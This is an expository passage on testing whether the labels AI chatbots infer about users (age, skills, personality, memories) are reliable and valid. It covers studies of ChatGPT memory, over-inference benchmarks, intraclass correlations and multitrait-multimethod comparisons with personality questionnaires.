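| Construct and definition | Age: born less than 18 years ago | Skill: cannot add and compare simple fractions without help | Extraversion: less sociable and assertive than most adults | Learning style: learns best from pictures, unlike students with other styles |
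| Kind | Fact | State of knowledge | Trait | A preference, used as if it were a need |
| How long it should hold | Until the 18th birthday | Until the student learns them | Years | Supposedly years |
| Evidence | Stated age, hours of use, age of the account | Wrong answers to fraction problems | Wording of messages, plans the user mentions | Questionnaire answers, clicks on diagrams |
| Rival explanations | A teacher who keeps school hours; a shared account | Typing errors; trouble reading the question | A busy week; writing in a second language | Better diagrams than text; a wish to finish quickly |
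| Criterion | Proof of age | New problems, solved without help | The user's own questionnaire and friends' ratings | A crossover experiment |
| Action | Turn on protections for teenagers | Teach fractions | Suggest quieter activities | Replace text with diagrams |
| What the action assumes | The protections suit people under 18 | The lesson works, and students who know fractions don't need it | Introverted users want quieter activities | Visual learners do best with pictures and other students with something else |

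"Is under 18" is the easiest label to check because a document can establish a user's age. But a developer who checked only the users who appeal would miss minors mistaken for adults. An adult whom ChatGPT treats as a teenager has a reason to prove their age, while a 15-year-old whom it treats as an adult has none.

A tutoring program can set new problems to find out in a few minutes whether a student knows fractions, though no document shows this. The pattern of mistakes also helps to distinguish a misunderstanding from a slip. A student who answers 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3 has probably added the numerators and denominators separately, while one who answers 5/7 may have mistyped 5/6. If the fractions lesson works, giving it only to students who can't do fractions is easy to justify, because they gain from it and the others would be wasting their time.

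The label "is introverted" has a weaker criterion, since users and their friends can disagree about it and both can be wrong. It is also unclear how a system should act on the label. An introverted user who has just moved to a new city may want help meeting people, not suggestions for quiet evenings at home.

A developer could fill in most of the entries for "is a visual learner" and get some encouraging results, because students do have preferences. But experiments don't support the assumption in the last row, which links the label to action, so the argument fails there. A developer who wrote down that assumption at the start would know to test it before building a classifier.

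### Why a label can match the conversation and still be wrong

Few developers publish written claims of this kind for their labels, but researchers can still study the labels. Dash and colleagues studied 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 ChatGPT users who had donated their chat histories. Of these entries, 96% were saved without a detectable request. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to sort the entries by content, and 52% included something about the user's psychology. Most of these concerned desires, but some recorded emotions or beliefs, such as a note that the user "has been feeling lonely at times".

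Dash and colleagues also tested how faithfully the memories reflect what users had said, by measuring word overlap. On average, 84% of the words in a memory appeared somewhere in the user's history, but only 47% appeared in the message that had triggered the memory. They describe the first result as 84% of memories being directly grounded in what users had said. Word overlap is a crude test of this, since "I was never a jazz fan" contains most of the words in "User is a jazz fan". The history also included earlier memories, so a mistaken memory could count as support for a later one.

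In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o compared each memory with the same history and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings were probably too harsh, because the information came from user-uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access.

Even if most of the memories are faithful to the conversations, they could still be wrong about the people. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". The user may well like Nirvana, but might also have been choosing music for someone else's party. Another asked for cheap meals that would give more energy during the day, and ChatGPT stored that he wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. That could have been a lasting goal or a passing thought. Treating one request as a lasting goal is a kind of overgeneralization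 that also occurs when researchers extract attributes from real chats. A third user asked ChatGPT to give someone, apparently a fictional character, a more interesting occupation. The memory correctly recorded the new job, creative director for a sustainable fashion brand, but reading it as a fact about the user would be a mistake.

Even a direct statement can be wrong. If a user says "I'm a visual learner", the memory "User is a visual learner" is grounded in what they said, but it doesn't show how they should be taught. Grounding belongs under the entry for evidence. It doesn't rule out rival explanations or establish how long the label holds, and it can't replace a criterion. Dash and colleagues compared the memories with what users had typed. Checking whether the memories are true would require a further step, such as asking the users.

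The study's percentages may not apply to ChatGPT's present memory system. The entries in the study were notes that ChatGPT saved during conversations. In June 2026, OpenAI began to introduce a memory that updates itself and a summary that users can correct. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes a companion feature called memory sources, which shows the information ChatGPT used to personalize an answer and lets the user edit or delete it.

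These changes deal with outdated labels better than with false ones. OpenAI says it evaluates memory by whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current. ChatGPT could do well on all three with a false label if it recalled the label, acted on it and updated its dates. Users can remove such a label through the summary, but only if they read it and recognize the mistake.

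### Recording where a label came from

A system can at least record where each label came from. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) recommends marking every stored item as stated by the user, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. The system should treat inferences without such a link as hypotheses. The memory system in *EverMemOS* (2026) makes a simpler distinction between explicit facts and implicit traits, and tracks conflicting evidence.

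Sun and colleagues based their recommendation on MirageBench, a benchmark they built to measure how often language models make claims about a user that go beyond the information they were given. They wrote or collected profiles of 150 fictional people, each with 15 attributes, and gave the models three facts about each person. The models then carried out six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a letter of recommendation and describing the person's apartment. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted every claim about the person in the responses into one of four categories.

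| Category | Meaning | Example, for a software engineer who climbs |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | Goes rock climbing |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | Would have a use for a chalk bag |
| Stereotype | Relies on a group the user belongs to | Has a modern, functional apartment |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the evidence | Keeps a few plants |

The over-inference rate is the share of claims in the last two categories:

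over-inference rate = (stereotype + fabricated) / all claims

Across 12 models and 143,616 claims, the rate ranged from 35% to 49% and averaged 41.6%. Fabrication accounted for 31.1 percentage points of this average and stereotypes for 10.5. The rate also varied by task, from 27% for the birthday gift to 58% for the apartment.

A model that has to describe an apartment it knows nothing about can only make things up or refuse, so these figures don't mean that 40% of what a chatbot remembers about its users is invented. When Sun and colleagues asked the same models to list what they could infer from the three facts and link each inference to its evidence, the judge found errors in only 0.7% to 4.6% of cases. The danger is that a system stores something a model made up for a letter or a dating profile and later treats it as a known fact about the user.

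The judge also classified claims using only the three facts, so a correct guess about the apartment still counted as over-inference. MirageBench, like the study of ChatGPT's memories, therefore measures whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true.

A language model that judges claims is itself a measuring instrument, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to such judges. Sun and colleagues compared their model judge's verdicts with the labels of one person, who labeled 400 claims without seeing the verdicts. The model and the person agreed on whether a claim was over-inference in 95% of cases. Because there was only one human annotator, it is unclear how often two people would have agreed.

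A small pilot by Sun and colleagues shows why recording the origin of each inference matters over time. Models kept profiles of two fictional users through eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes, including an "urban professional lifestyle" that it kept after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The instructions had told the models to retain earlier attributes, so the profiles were bound to grow, but the researchers found no case in which any model withdrew an inference because the user later contradicted it. A system that linked each inference to its evidence could find the inferences that new information undermines.

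Developers shouldn't leave the marking entirely to the model that made the inference. Most of the 12 models were fairly good at telling which of their own responses contained more over-inference, but their estimates of how much they over-inferred overall were unreliable. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, classed 13% of its claims as over-inference, the lowest figure for any model, while the judge put the figure at 48.7%, the highest. A label marked "stated" should point to a message in which the user said it, so that another program or a person can check.

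### Benchmarks that plant the answer

Researchers can check what a model infers about a fictional user because they already know the truth. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, used fictional users to test whether models can discover preferences by asking questions. GPT-4o played a user with up to three hidden preferences, and the tested model could ask one question per turn for up to ten turns. After each turn, the tested model answered the user's original request, and it succeeded if the answer satisfied every hidden preference. In one case, a user who avoids spicy food wanted restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions on its third question, whereas Qwen2.5-7B digressed into regional dishes and festivals and reached the subject of diet on its fifth.

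The benchmark also included a game of 20 Questions and a summarization task, and success rates across it ranged from 32% to 98%. With three hidden preferences, the models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping. In the summarization task, the models did much better when the simulated user could volunteer comments on a draft.

The benchmark's design guarantees most of what a validation would have to establish: the preference exists, the simulated user knows it and answers truthfully, and it does not change. The instructions to GPT-4o provide a perfect criterion. Real users may have no settled preference or may describe it badly, and whether a system should ask them or simply act is a separate decision. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model finds a preference that is known to exist.

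A researcher could apply the same method to learning styles by having GPT-4o play a student who is a "visual learner" and answers every question accordingly. A capable model would probably identify the style within a few turns, but even perfect accuracy would not be evidence that real students come in such types. *PAL-Bench* (2026) has the same limitation. It creates fictional people with personalities and generates photo albums containing planned clues for a model to find. Success shows that the model can read those clues, but real albums may not contain clues to their owners' personalities.

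Failure on these benchmarks is more informative, because a model that can't discover a preference that a cooperative user would reveal if asked is unlikely to infer one from ordinary conversation. Researchers could also include simulated users with no preference on the matter and count how often a model reports one anyway.

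## Checking that the system gives the same answer twice

A developer can start testing a label before finding a criterion to compare it against. If a system labels a message frustrated and a minute later labels the same message calm, the developer knows without asking the user that at least one label is wrong. Repeating the inference also takes less effort than any other check.

### What each repetition exposes

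Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Retesting is still necessary at a temperature of zero, according to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), because rounding in the computer's arithmetic can vary and the provider may update the model without telling anyone. Some services also cache responses, returning a stored one when the same request comes again, so two scores may agree perfectly because the model ran only once.

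A consistency test should use the system in the same form that its users do. In *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), GPT-4o mini rated metaphors on qualities such as how easy they are to picture, in two separate sessions. The two sets of ratings correlated at .98 or .99 when the researchers used the model's programming interface, but only at .66 to .91 when they used the ChatGPT website.

Repeating the inference on identical input exposes only the randomness. To find other sources of error, the developer has to change something.

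| What changes | Error this exposes | Error it can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Randomness in the output | Anything that is the same in every run |
| The wording of the prompt | Dependence on how the developer phrased the instruction | Mistakes the model makes under every wording |
| The model, or its version | Readings peculiar to one model | Mistakes that the models share |
| The sample of the user's text | Dependence on which messages the system saw | Mistakes that affect all of the user's messages, such as reading a second-language writer as blunt |

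Prompt wording is easy to overlook as a source of inconsistency because each product uses only one wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that if a model's output barely varies, scoring the same responses again will give a reliability of 1.000 even if the scores depend heavily on the phrasing. Rescoring with reworded instructions gives a more informative figure, but it is imprecise if there are only three wordings.

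To test whether a label depends on which text was sampled, a developer could split a user's messages into odd- and even-numbered sets, so that both cover the same period, and check whether the system infers the same label from each.

### The intraclass correlation

Researchers often summarize repeated runs with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from consistent differences between the items, such as messages, and how much comes from the runs disagreeing. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, give a formula for one run and another for the mean of k runs:

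ICC for a single run = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSE)

ICC for the mean of k runs = (MSB − MSE) / MSB

MSB, the between-item mean square, is k times the variance of the items' average scores. MSE, the error mean square, measures the variation that remains after subtracting each item's average and any shift that affects a whole run.

Suppose a chatbot scores a set of messages for frustration four times, with a between-item mean square of 50 and an error mean square of 10. The ICC for a single run is (50 − 10) / (50 + 3 × 10) = 0.50. For the mean of the four runs it is (50 − 10) / 50 = 0.80.

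The gap arises because averaging reduces the error variance. The between-item mean square (50) equals k times the variance of the consistent differences between items, plus the error variance (10). With four runs, the consistent differences have a variance of (50 − 10) / 4 = 10. This equals the error variance in one run, so half the variation in single scores is noise. Averaging four runs cuts the error variance to 2.5, so consistent differences account for 10 / 12.5 = 0.80 of the variation in the averaged scores.

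Koo and Li advise choosing the formula that matches how people will take the measurement in practice. For a live chatbot that calls the model once before replying, the correct figure is 0.50, because 0.80 applies to the average of four calls. The chatbot could average four calls, but that would cost four times as much, and reaching 0.90 would take nine calls. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a single run with an ICC of 0.50 puts two random messages in the same order as the model's long-run average about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

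As a rule of thumb, Koo and Li call an intraclass correlation below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. They recommend testing at least 30 varied items and judging reliability by the confidence interval instead of the estimate alone.

Runs can have an excellent intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) and still give different scores. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models each scored 996 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 4. The GPT model had a single-run ICC of .935, but two runs gave exactly the same score only 36% of the time, with an average difference of 0.24 points. These differences may not matter for ranking answers, but if a system acts whenever a score passes a cutoff, the developer should also count how often a rerun changes the action.

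An ICC from repeated runs also applies only to the prompt and model that produced it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that if a particular wording makes the model overrate some items and underrate others, it does so in every run, so the ICC counts the distortion as a consistent difference between items.

Agreement between runs of one prompt can hide how much the results depend on its wording. Suppose the differences between users that hold under any wording have a variance of 10, the distortions specific to each wording have a variance of 5, and the run-to-run noise has a variance of 5. With one fixed prompt, the single-run ICC is (10 + 5) / 20 = 0.75, but only 10 / 20 = 0.50 of the variation would carry over to another wording. Averaging four runs of the same prompt raises that share to 10 / (10 + 5 + 1.25), or about 0.62. Averaging one run from each of four wordings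 raises it to 10 / (10 + 1.25 + 1.25) = 0.80 with the same number of calls.

### Four runs on fifteen phone calls

*Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States*, published in May 2026 by Krzemińska and colleagues at the telecom company Orange, reports the most detailed test of this kind on user states. The researchers divided 15 anonymized calls from a call center, 52 minutes in total, into 552 segments. They gave the audio and an accurate transcript to OpenAI's GPT-4o audio and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model processed every segment four times at a temperature of 0.3, with caching turned off in the researchers' software.

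The researchers compared 213 metrics. Some were simple counts, such as the number of words in a turn, while others required interpretation, such as the speaker's extraversion or how far their mood had shifted. To pass, a metric needed a single-run ICC of at least 0.90 in all three models. Only 31 (14.6%) passed. Averaging the four runs raised the number to 89.

The models differed greatly in which metrics they could score consistently. The table shows how many metrics reached 0.90 in a single run, overall and for five of the study's ten groups.

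| Type of metric | Number of metrics | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 64 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Engagement | 46 | 17 | 44 | 24 |
| Cognitive style | 23 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Relevance and consistency of replies | 15 | 3 | 15 | 8 |
| Personality and personalization | 12 | 11 | 4 | 12 |
| All metrics | 213 | 46 | 126 | 88 |

Emotion metrics were the least consistent, and even the three that Gemini 2.0 Flash repeated well were counts of pronouns and words. The models were fairly consistent about valence, meaning how positive or negative a segment sounded, with single-run ICCs of 0.88, 0.91 and 0.93. But for the change in valence from one turn to the next, the ICCs were 0.05, −0.03 and 0.25. (An estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance.) The drop is partly expected, since subtracting one noisy reading from another keeps both errors and removes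 much of what the readings share. It is still a problem for live systems, because developers would want a chatbot to detect a sudden change of mood.

Passing the test did not mean that the models agreed with one another. Only nine of the 31 metrics had nearly identical values in all three models. For five, no two models agreed acceptably, although each model's own values were consistent across repeated runs.

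### Testing again after a model change

Upgrading a model can make a particular score less reliable even when reliability improves overall. The newer of the two Gemini models repeated far more metrics reliably than the older one. The ICC for the user's response time rose from 0.003, almost pure noise, to 0.999, but the single-run ICC for extraversion fell from 0.998 to 0.72. A developer who had validated an extraversion score on the older version would have missed this drop by checking only overall reliability.

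Anyone who relies on a label should keep a fixed set of test inputs and rerun it after every change of model or prompt, and at intervals in between in case the provider has changed something without notice. They should also compare the new scores with the old ones, since a new version may be just as consistent but rate everyone as more frustrated than the old one did.

For that comparison, the single-run formula above, ICC(3,1), ignores any shift that affects all the scores in a run equally. If the new version added ten points to every frustration score, ICC(3,1) would not fall, but a chatbot that offers help above a fixed score would start offering it to more people. For retests, Koo and Li recommend a version of the ICC that counts such shifts as error. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest calculating both, because a clear gap between them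 reveals a shift.

The formula printed in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* has a mistake of this kind. It is labelled ICC(3,1) but uses the within-item mean square, which includes shifts between runs, instead of the error mean square. As Liljequist and colleagues show, this is the formula for a different coefficient, ICC(1). The mistake probably changes the results very little, because there is no reason to expect four runs of the same model on the same recording to differ systematically, and without such shifts the two formulas nearly agree.

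The small sample is a more serious limitation. Fifteen calls contain at most 30 speakers, and the researchers calculated reliability across segments instead of people. A caller's extraversion doesn't change during a three-and-a-half-minute call, so a good measure should score all of that caller's segments about the same. But a model that rated the caller as outgoing in one segment and shy in the next could still have a high ICC if it repeated both ratings in every run.

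Newer models have also replaced all three. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), more recent models predicted 340 people's answers to two survey questions, ten times each. Single-run ICCs were about 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash, but only 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini. Recent models can be very reliable, but a developer can't assume that a model is reliable because it is new.

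### Signaling the same attribute in different ways

A user may tell a system that they are 62, or the system may infer it from only a first name and some earlier messages. If "is 62" works as a single label in the user model, the system should behave in much the same way in both cases.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested this with seven models and ten fictional users, each defined by one age, gender or ethnicity. They signaled the attribute in six ways: an explicit statement or a typical name, each placed in either the user's message or the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), and a conversation history written by either real people or a language model. The models gave more than ten million responses to 1,666 questions, such as whether the user should see a doctor, what salary to ask for, and who was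 at fault in a quarrel described on Reddit.

The six cues produced results that correlated between .91 and .96, but the differences between groups, such as older and younger users, depended on which cue was used. The researchers looked for these differences in 24 combinations of task and attribute. They found statistically significant differences in only one combination with names in the system prompt, in 20 with explicit statements in the user's message, and in nine with real conversation histories. Only two of those nine showed exactly the same differences with any other cue.

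The high correlations mostly reflect differences between the questions. A model will recommend a doctor for chest pain but not for a paper cut, however it learns the user's age. This agreement can hide a smaller effect of age. For salary advice, all correlations between cues were above .98, yet the models recommended up to $5,000 more to older users when the prompt stated their age, but not when it only implied it.

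The effect could also change direction. On the Reddit quarrels and a task about political writing, conversation histories often lowered the figures for White users and raised them for Black users, while explicit statements did the reverse.

The experiment measured only the models' behavior, so it can't distinguish a model that failed to infer an attribute from one that inferred it but didn't use it. Weeber and colleagues also did not control the topics of the conversation histories, which may explain some of the differences. Still, a developer who tests a system by typing "I am 62" can't assume that the results apply to users whose age the system has to guess. And when a system turns a hint into the written memory "User is 62" and adds it to later prompts, the guess may influence its answers more than the hint did.

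### When a good reliability figure means little

If a system gives nearly everyone the same label, the ICC can depend on a handful of cases. Suppose a system checks 552 segments for contradictions four times and flags only one segment, in three of the four runs. The single-run ICC is 0.67. It would be 0 if the system had flagged that segment in only one run, and 1.00 if it had flagged it in all four. If the system had flagged nothing, the ICC would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero. The outputs are almost identical in all these cases, and they give very little evidence of whether the system can recognize a contradiction.

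Krzemińska and colleagues excluded metrics with at least 99% of results in one category. Even so, the appendix to *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* gives exactly 0.667 for three of Gemini 2.0 Flash's yes-or-no flags (contradictions, factual errors and overlong replies), so those figures may depend on very few segments. Developers should also check the raw output when results are perfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an ICC of 1 for all 15 metrics of relevance and consistency, with the same settings that produced almost random readings of emotional change. Developers should report how often each label occurs and include enough clear cases of the rarer ones in the test.

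A system can also repeat the same mistake consistently. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) describes a model that inferred how fans would rate an experience from what they had written about it. Over 11,020 sessions, scores from different runs correlated .992, and two runs gave the same score 87% of the time, but the predictions agreed with the ground truth only 67% of the time. One fan complained about paying forty dollars for parking and said they would return only if invited or given free tickets. The model predicted a 5 in all three runs, but more runs would not show whether the fan would have given a 5.

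Averaging repeated runs doesn't remove this kind of error. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), a model rated academic papers, and a fixed cutoff turned its scores into decisions to accept or reject. Chance-corrected agreement between these decisions and the true outcomes stayed at about 0.05 however many of the five runs the researchers averaged, because the model's scores were poorly aligned with the cutoff. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) likewise found that language models can score personality consistently but inaccurately. Only a comparison with evidence from outside the system can reveal such errors.

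## Checking that a personality score measures personality

The usual outside evidence for a personality score is a questionnaire that the person fills in. Most researchers who test language models use one based on the Big Five: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (being organized and thorough), extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). The IPIP-50, a free questionnaire, has ten statements for each trait, and people rate how accurately each one describes them. Shorter questionnaires, such as the BFI-10 and the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, have only two per trait.

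These questionnaires are an imperfect criterion. They record how people see themselves or would like to be seen, and someone who compares themselves with very messy friends may report being tidy. The short versions are also unreliable. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) reports Cronbach's alphas for the Ten-Item Personality Inventory ranging from .32 for agreeableness to .70 for extraversion among Italian Facebook users. Alpha tends to understate the reliability of this inventory, though, because the two statements for each trait often cover different aspects of it.

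### Two traits, two methods

If a model's extraversion scores correlate with an extraversion questionnaire, the model might be measuring extraversion or something broader, such as how pleasant a person sounds. To distinguish these possibilities, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant validity if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of other traits.

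Agreement between two measures of a trait is evidence of validity only if the methods are different. Campbell and Fiske described reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a continuum in between. Agreement between two runs of the same model is at the reliability end, and agreement between two language models is only a little further along.

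Here is a small matrix with invented figures. Reliabilities are in parentheses.

| | Extraversion, questionnaire | Conscientiousness, questionnaire | Extraversion, model | Conscientiousness, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, questionnaire | (.65) | | | |
| Conscientiousness, questionnaire | .15 | (.65) | | |
| Extraversion, model | .30 | .20 | (.95) | |
| Conscientiousness, model | .20 | .30 | .65 | (.95) |

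The model and the questionnaire correlate .30 on each trait. That is modest evidence of convergence, and it is slightly higher than the .20 between the model's score for one trait and the questionnaire's score for the other. But Campbell and Fiske also expected a measure to agree more with a different method's measure of the same trait than with the same method's measure of a different trait. The model fails this badly. Its extraversion score correlates .30 with the extraversion questionnaire and .65 with its own conscientiousness score. (They also wanted the traits to relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, which takes at least three traits to check.)

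Scores on the two questionnaires correlate only .15 in the same people, so a real link between extraversion and conscientiousness probably explains little of the model's .65. What the model's scores share with the two questionnaires accounts for only about .10 of it. Most of the rest probably comes from a general impression, with fluent and cheerful writers getting high scores on everything. The model mostly produces one score under two names, but a developer who looked only at the two correlations of .30 would conclude that it measures two traits, each somewhat weakly. If a system subtracted one score from the other to find out which trait stands out in a user, the result would correlate only .18 with the same difference on the questionnaires.

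Psychologists call this a halo effect, and human judges are prone to it too. In 1920 Edward Thorndike thought a correlation of .63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices was unreasonably high. One of Campbell and Fiske's matrices uses data from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty were reliable (.82 and .80) but correlated .74 with each other. Their correlations with a word-association test of the same traits were only .13 and .12. The test was unreliable, which partly explains these low correlations but not the .74 between the two ratings.

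Some evidence suggests that AI systems have the same problem. *Beyond Scales and Essays* tested a chatbot's personality interviews on 189 people, using a multitrait-multimethod design. The interview scores agreed well with questionnaire scores but were weaker at distinguishing between traits.

### From Facebook likes to interviews

Researchers were inferring personality from online behavior long before they had chatbots. In 2013 Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used Facebook likes to predict private traits, and others later used the wording of posts. The approach became notorious when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to profile voters. The researchers' programs had to learn from many users who had also filled in questionnaires, but language models can infer traits without this special training. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of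 Social Media Users* (2023), Peters and Matz gave people's status updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' trait scores correlated .29 on average with the users' self-reports.

Later results with social media were no better. Marengo and colleagues gave two years of posts by 1,214 users to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro and ran each model ten times on each year's posts. Even after all the runs were averaged, the models' scores correlated with users' self-reports at only .13 to .23. The two models' scores correlated much more strongly with each other, at .58 to .83. This suggests that both models respond to the same features of the posts, but those features may have little to do with how the users see themselves.

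People reveal more in a long interview than in a status update, so interviews might give better results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* tested three models on interviews with 555 American adults, 518 of whom had usable BFI-10 scores. The participants included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year college students. They talked about the previous day and then mostly about difficult or happy events and how they coped.

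The models' scores were highly repeatable, with intraclass correlations of .81 to 1.00 for the five traits over three runs on 50 of the participants. But the highest correlation with self-report was .27, for the single statement "tends to be lazy". The highest for a whole trait was .25, for conscientiousness. For "is outgoing, sociable", the correlations were slightly negative for all three models.

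The researchers also sorted the trait scores into low, moderate and high and calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa stayed below .10. The models gave too many moderate and high scores, especially for agreeableness and conscientiousness, where they put up to 300 more people in the high group than the questionnaire did. The participants had rated themselves slightly below the midpoint on both traits, so a model that gave everyone ordinary, favorable scores would score them too high. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, adds GPT-5 mini, with similar results. It also reports that the models agreed much better with one another on traits (intraclass correlations of .54 to .76) than with the participants.

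### Why a smaller study found more agreement

*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Tartu, reported much better results. Gemini 2.5 Flash interviewed people to assess their personalities, and a separate model scored the transcripts. The designs differ in several ways.

| | The 555 interviews | The Tartu study |
|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 518 | 33 |
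| Topics | The previous day, stressful and happy events, coping | 20 questions, four written for each trait |
| Follow-up questions | Interviewers kept to a script | The model could probe further, for up to ten replies per question |
| Questionnaire | 10 statements | 50 statements |
| Best correlation for each trait | At most .25 | .38 (agreeableness) to .58 (extraversion) |

Chance could account for part of the gap. With 33 people, the 95% confidence interval around the Tartu correlation for conscientiousness (.42) runs from about .09 to .67, which includes the .25 from the larger study. Chance is a less convincing explanation for extraversion, where the interval runs from about .30 to .77 and the larger study found no correlation.

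The chatbot's questions probably matter more. To assess extraversion, the Tartu chatbot asked whether people would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. A firefighter's account of a fire may contain nothing comparable. But an answer to the Tartu question is close to a questionnaire answer, so the two methods are less independent than they look, and some of their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. All the participants also talked to the chatbot before answering the questionnaire, and may have tried to be consistent with what they had just said. The longer questionnaire would also have increased the agreement, because its scores contain less random error.

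Another possible reason is that Zhu, Li and colleagues removed common English words from the interviews before giving them to the models. The standard list of these words includes "not", so "not sociable" could have become "sociable". But this is unlikely to be the main problem. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini the same interviews in conversational form, and its best correlation was only .16.

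Models can sometimes score personality without trait-specific questions. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven models score people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as ratings by other people usually do, and the average of the seven models agreed best. This is the strongest evidence that a model can infer personality from what people say without being asked about it. Interviews about fires and illnesses may be an unusually poor source, because the event determines so much of what people say.

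Training on questionnaire scores can also raise the correlations. After Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews, its scores for the remaining people correlated .72 with self-report for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness in the better of two runs, although the correlation for openness remained slightly below zero. These figures need checking because the participants came from five studies with different interview questions. If firefighters rated themselves as more conscientious than students did, a model could do well just by recognizing firefighters. A simpler model in the same paper got its best result for conscientiousness (.58) after training on only 82 people and did worse with 414. That pattern would fit a model that had learned only which study each person was in, though Zhu and colleagues suggest that untuned settings may be responsible.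 Calculating the correlations separately within each of the five groups would help show whether the models were relying on differences between the studies.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them. A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

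If the model's scores have a reliability of .95 and the questionnaire's have .65, correcting for unreliability raises the best correlation in the 555 interviews from .27 to .27 / √(.95 × .65), or about .34. The variance that the two measures share (the correlation squared) rises from 7% to 12%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed reliabilities. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues report alphas from .43 to .69 for the BFI-10 in these interviews, and a reliability of .43 would raise the corrected correlation to .42. A less reliable questionnaire leads to a larger correction, which makes the model look better, so anyone who reports a corrected correlation should also report the raw one. Marengo and colleagues report both, and their correlation for openness rises from .20 to .31 after correction.

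The correction also removes only random error, so it can't remove a halo, which affects a person's scores in the same way every time. In the invented matrix, the correction raises the agreement between model and questionnaire from .30 to .38, but it also raises the correlation between the model's two traits from .65 to .68. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends correcting the whole matrix for random error by estimating each trait from several indicators, and then testing the differences between correlations statistically. Campbell and Fiske's original method compares raw correlations by eye.

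A correlation of .34 can be useful for studying groups. If the scores are normally distributed, users the model places in the top half for a trait will average about half a standard deviation higher on it than those in the bottom half. A researcher comparing thousands of people could easily detect that difference.

The score gives very little information about one person. The model would rank two random users correctly on extraversion about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If it places a user at the 84th percentile, a chatbot that treats them as an extravert is doing little better than guessing. The best estimate of that user's true position is about the 63rd percentile, with a 95% range from roughly the 7th to the 98th.

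### When the model already knows the person

Cao and Kosinski (2024) found much higher correlations for famous people. In *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities*, they had ChatGPT-4 fill in the Ten-Item Personality Inventory about 226 public figures. Its scores correlated .76 to .87 with the average ratings of human judges, compared with .56 to .66 for individual judges.

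The criterion here was other people's opinion. ChatGPT-4 was asked how far "most people" would agree with each statement, and the judges were members of the public who mostly knew these celebrities from the media. ChatGPT-4 had been trained on huge amounts of text by people with similar opinions. Cao and Kosinski suggest that it may have learned to repeat common pairings, such as "Trump" with "extraverted", though they think it might also have learned something like the way people form impressions. Its scores were slightly closer to the public's for celebrities with more Wikipedia page views, which is consistent with both explanations.

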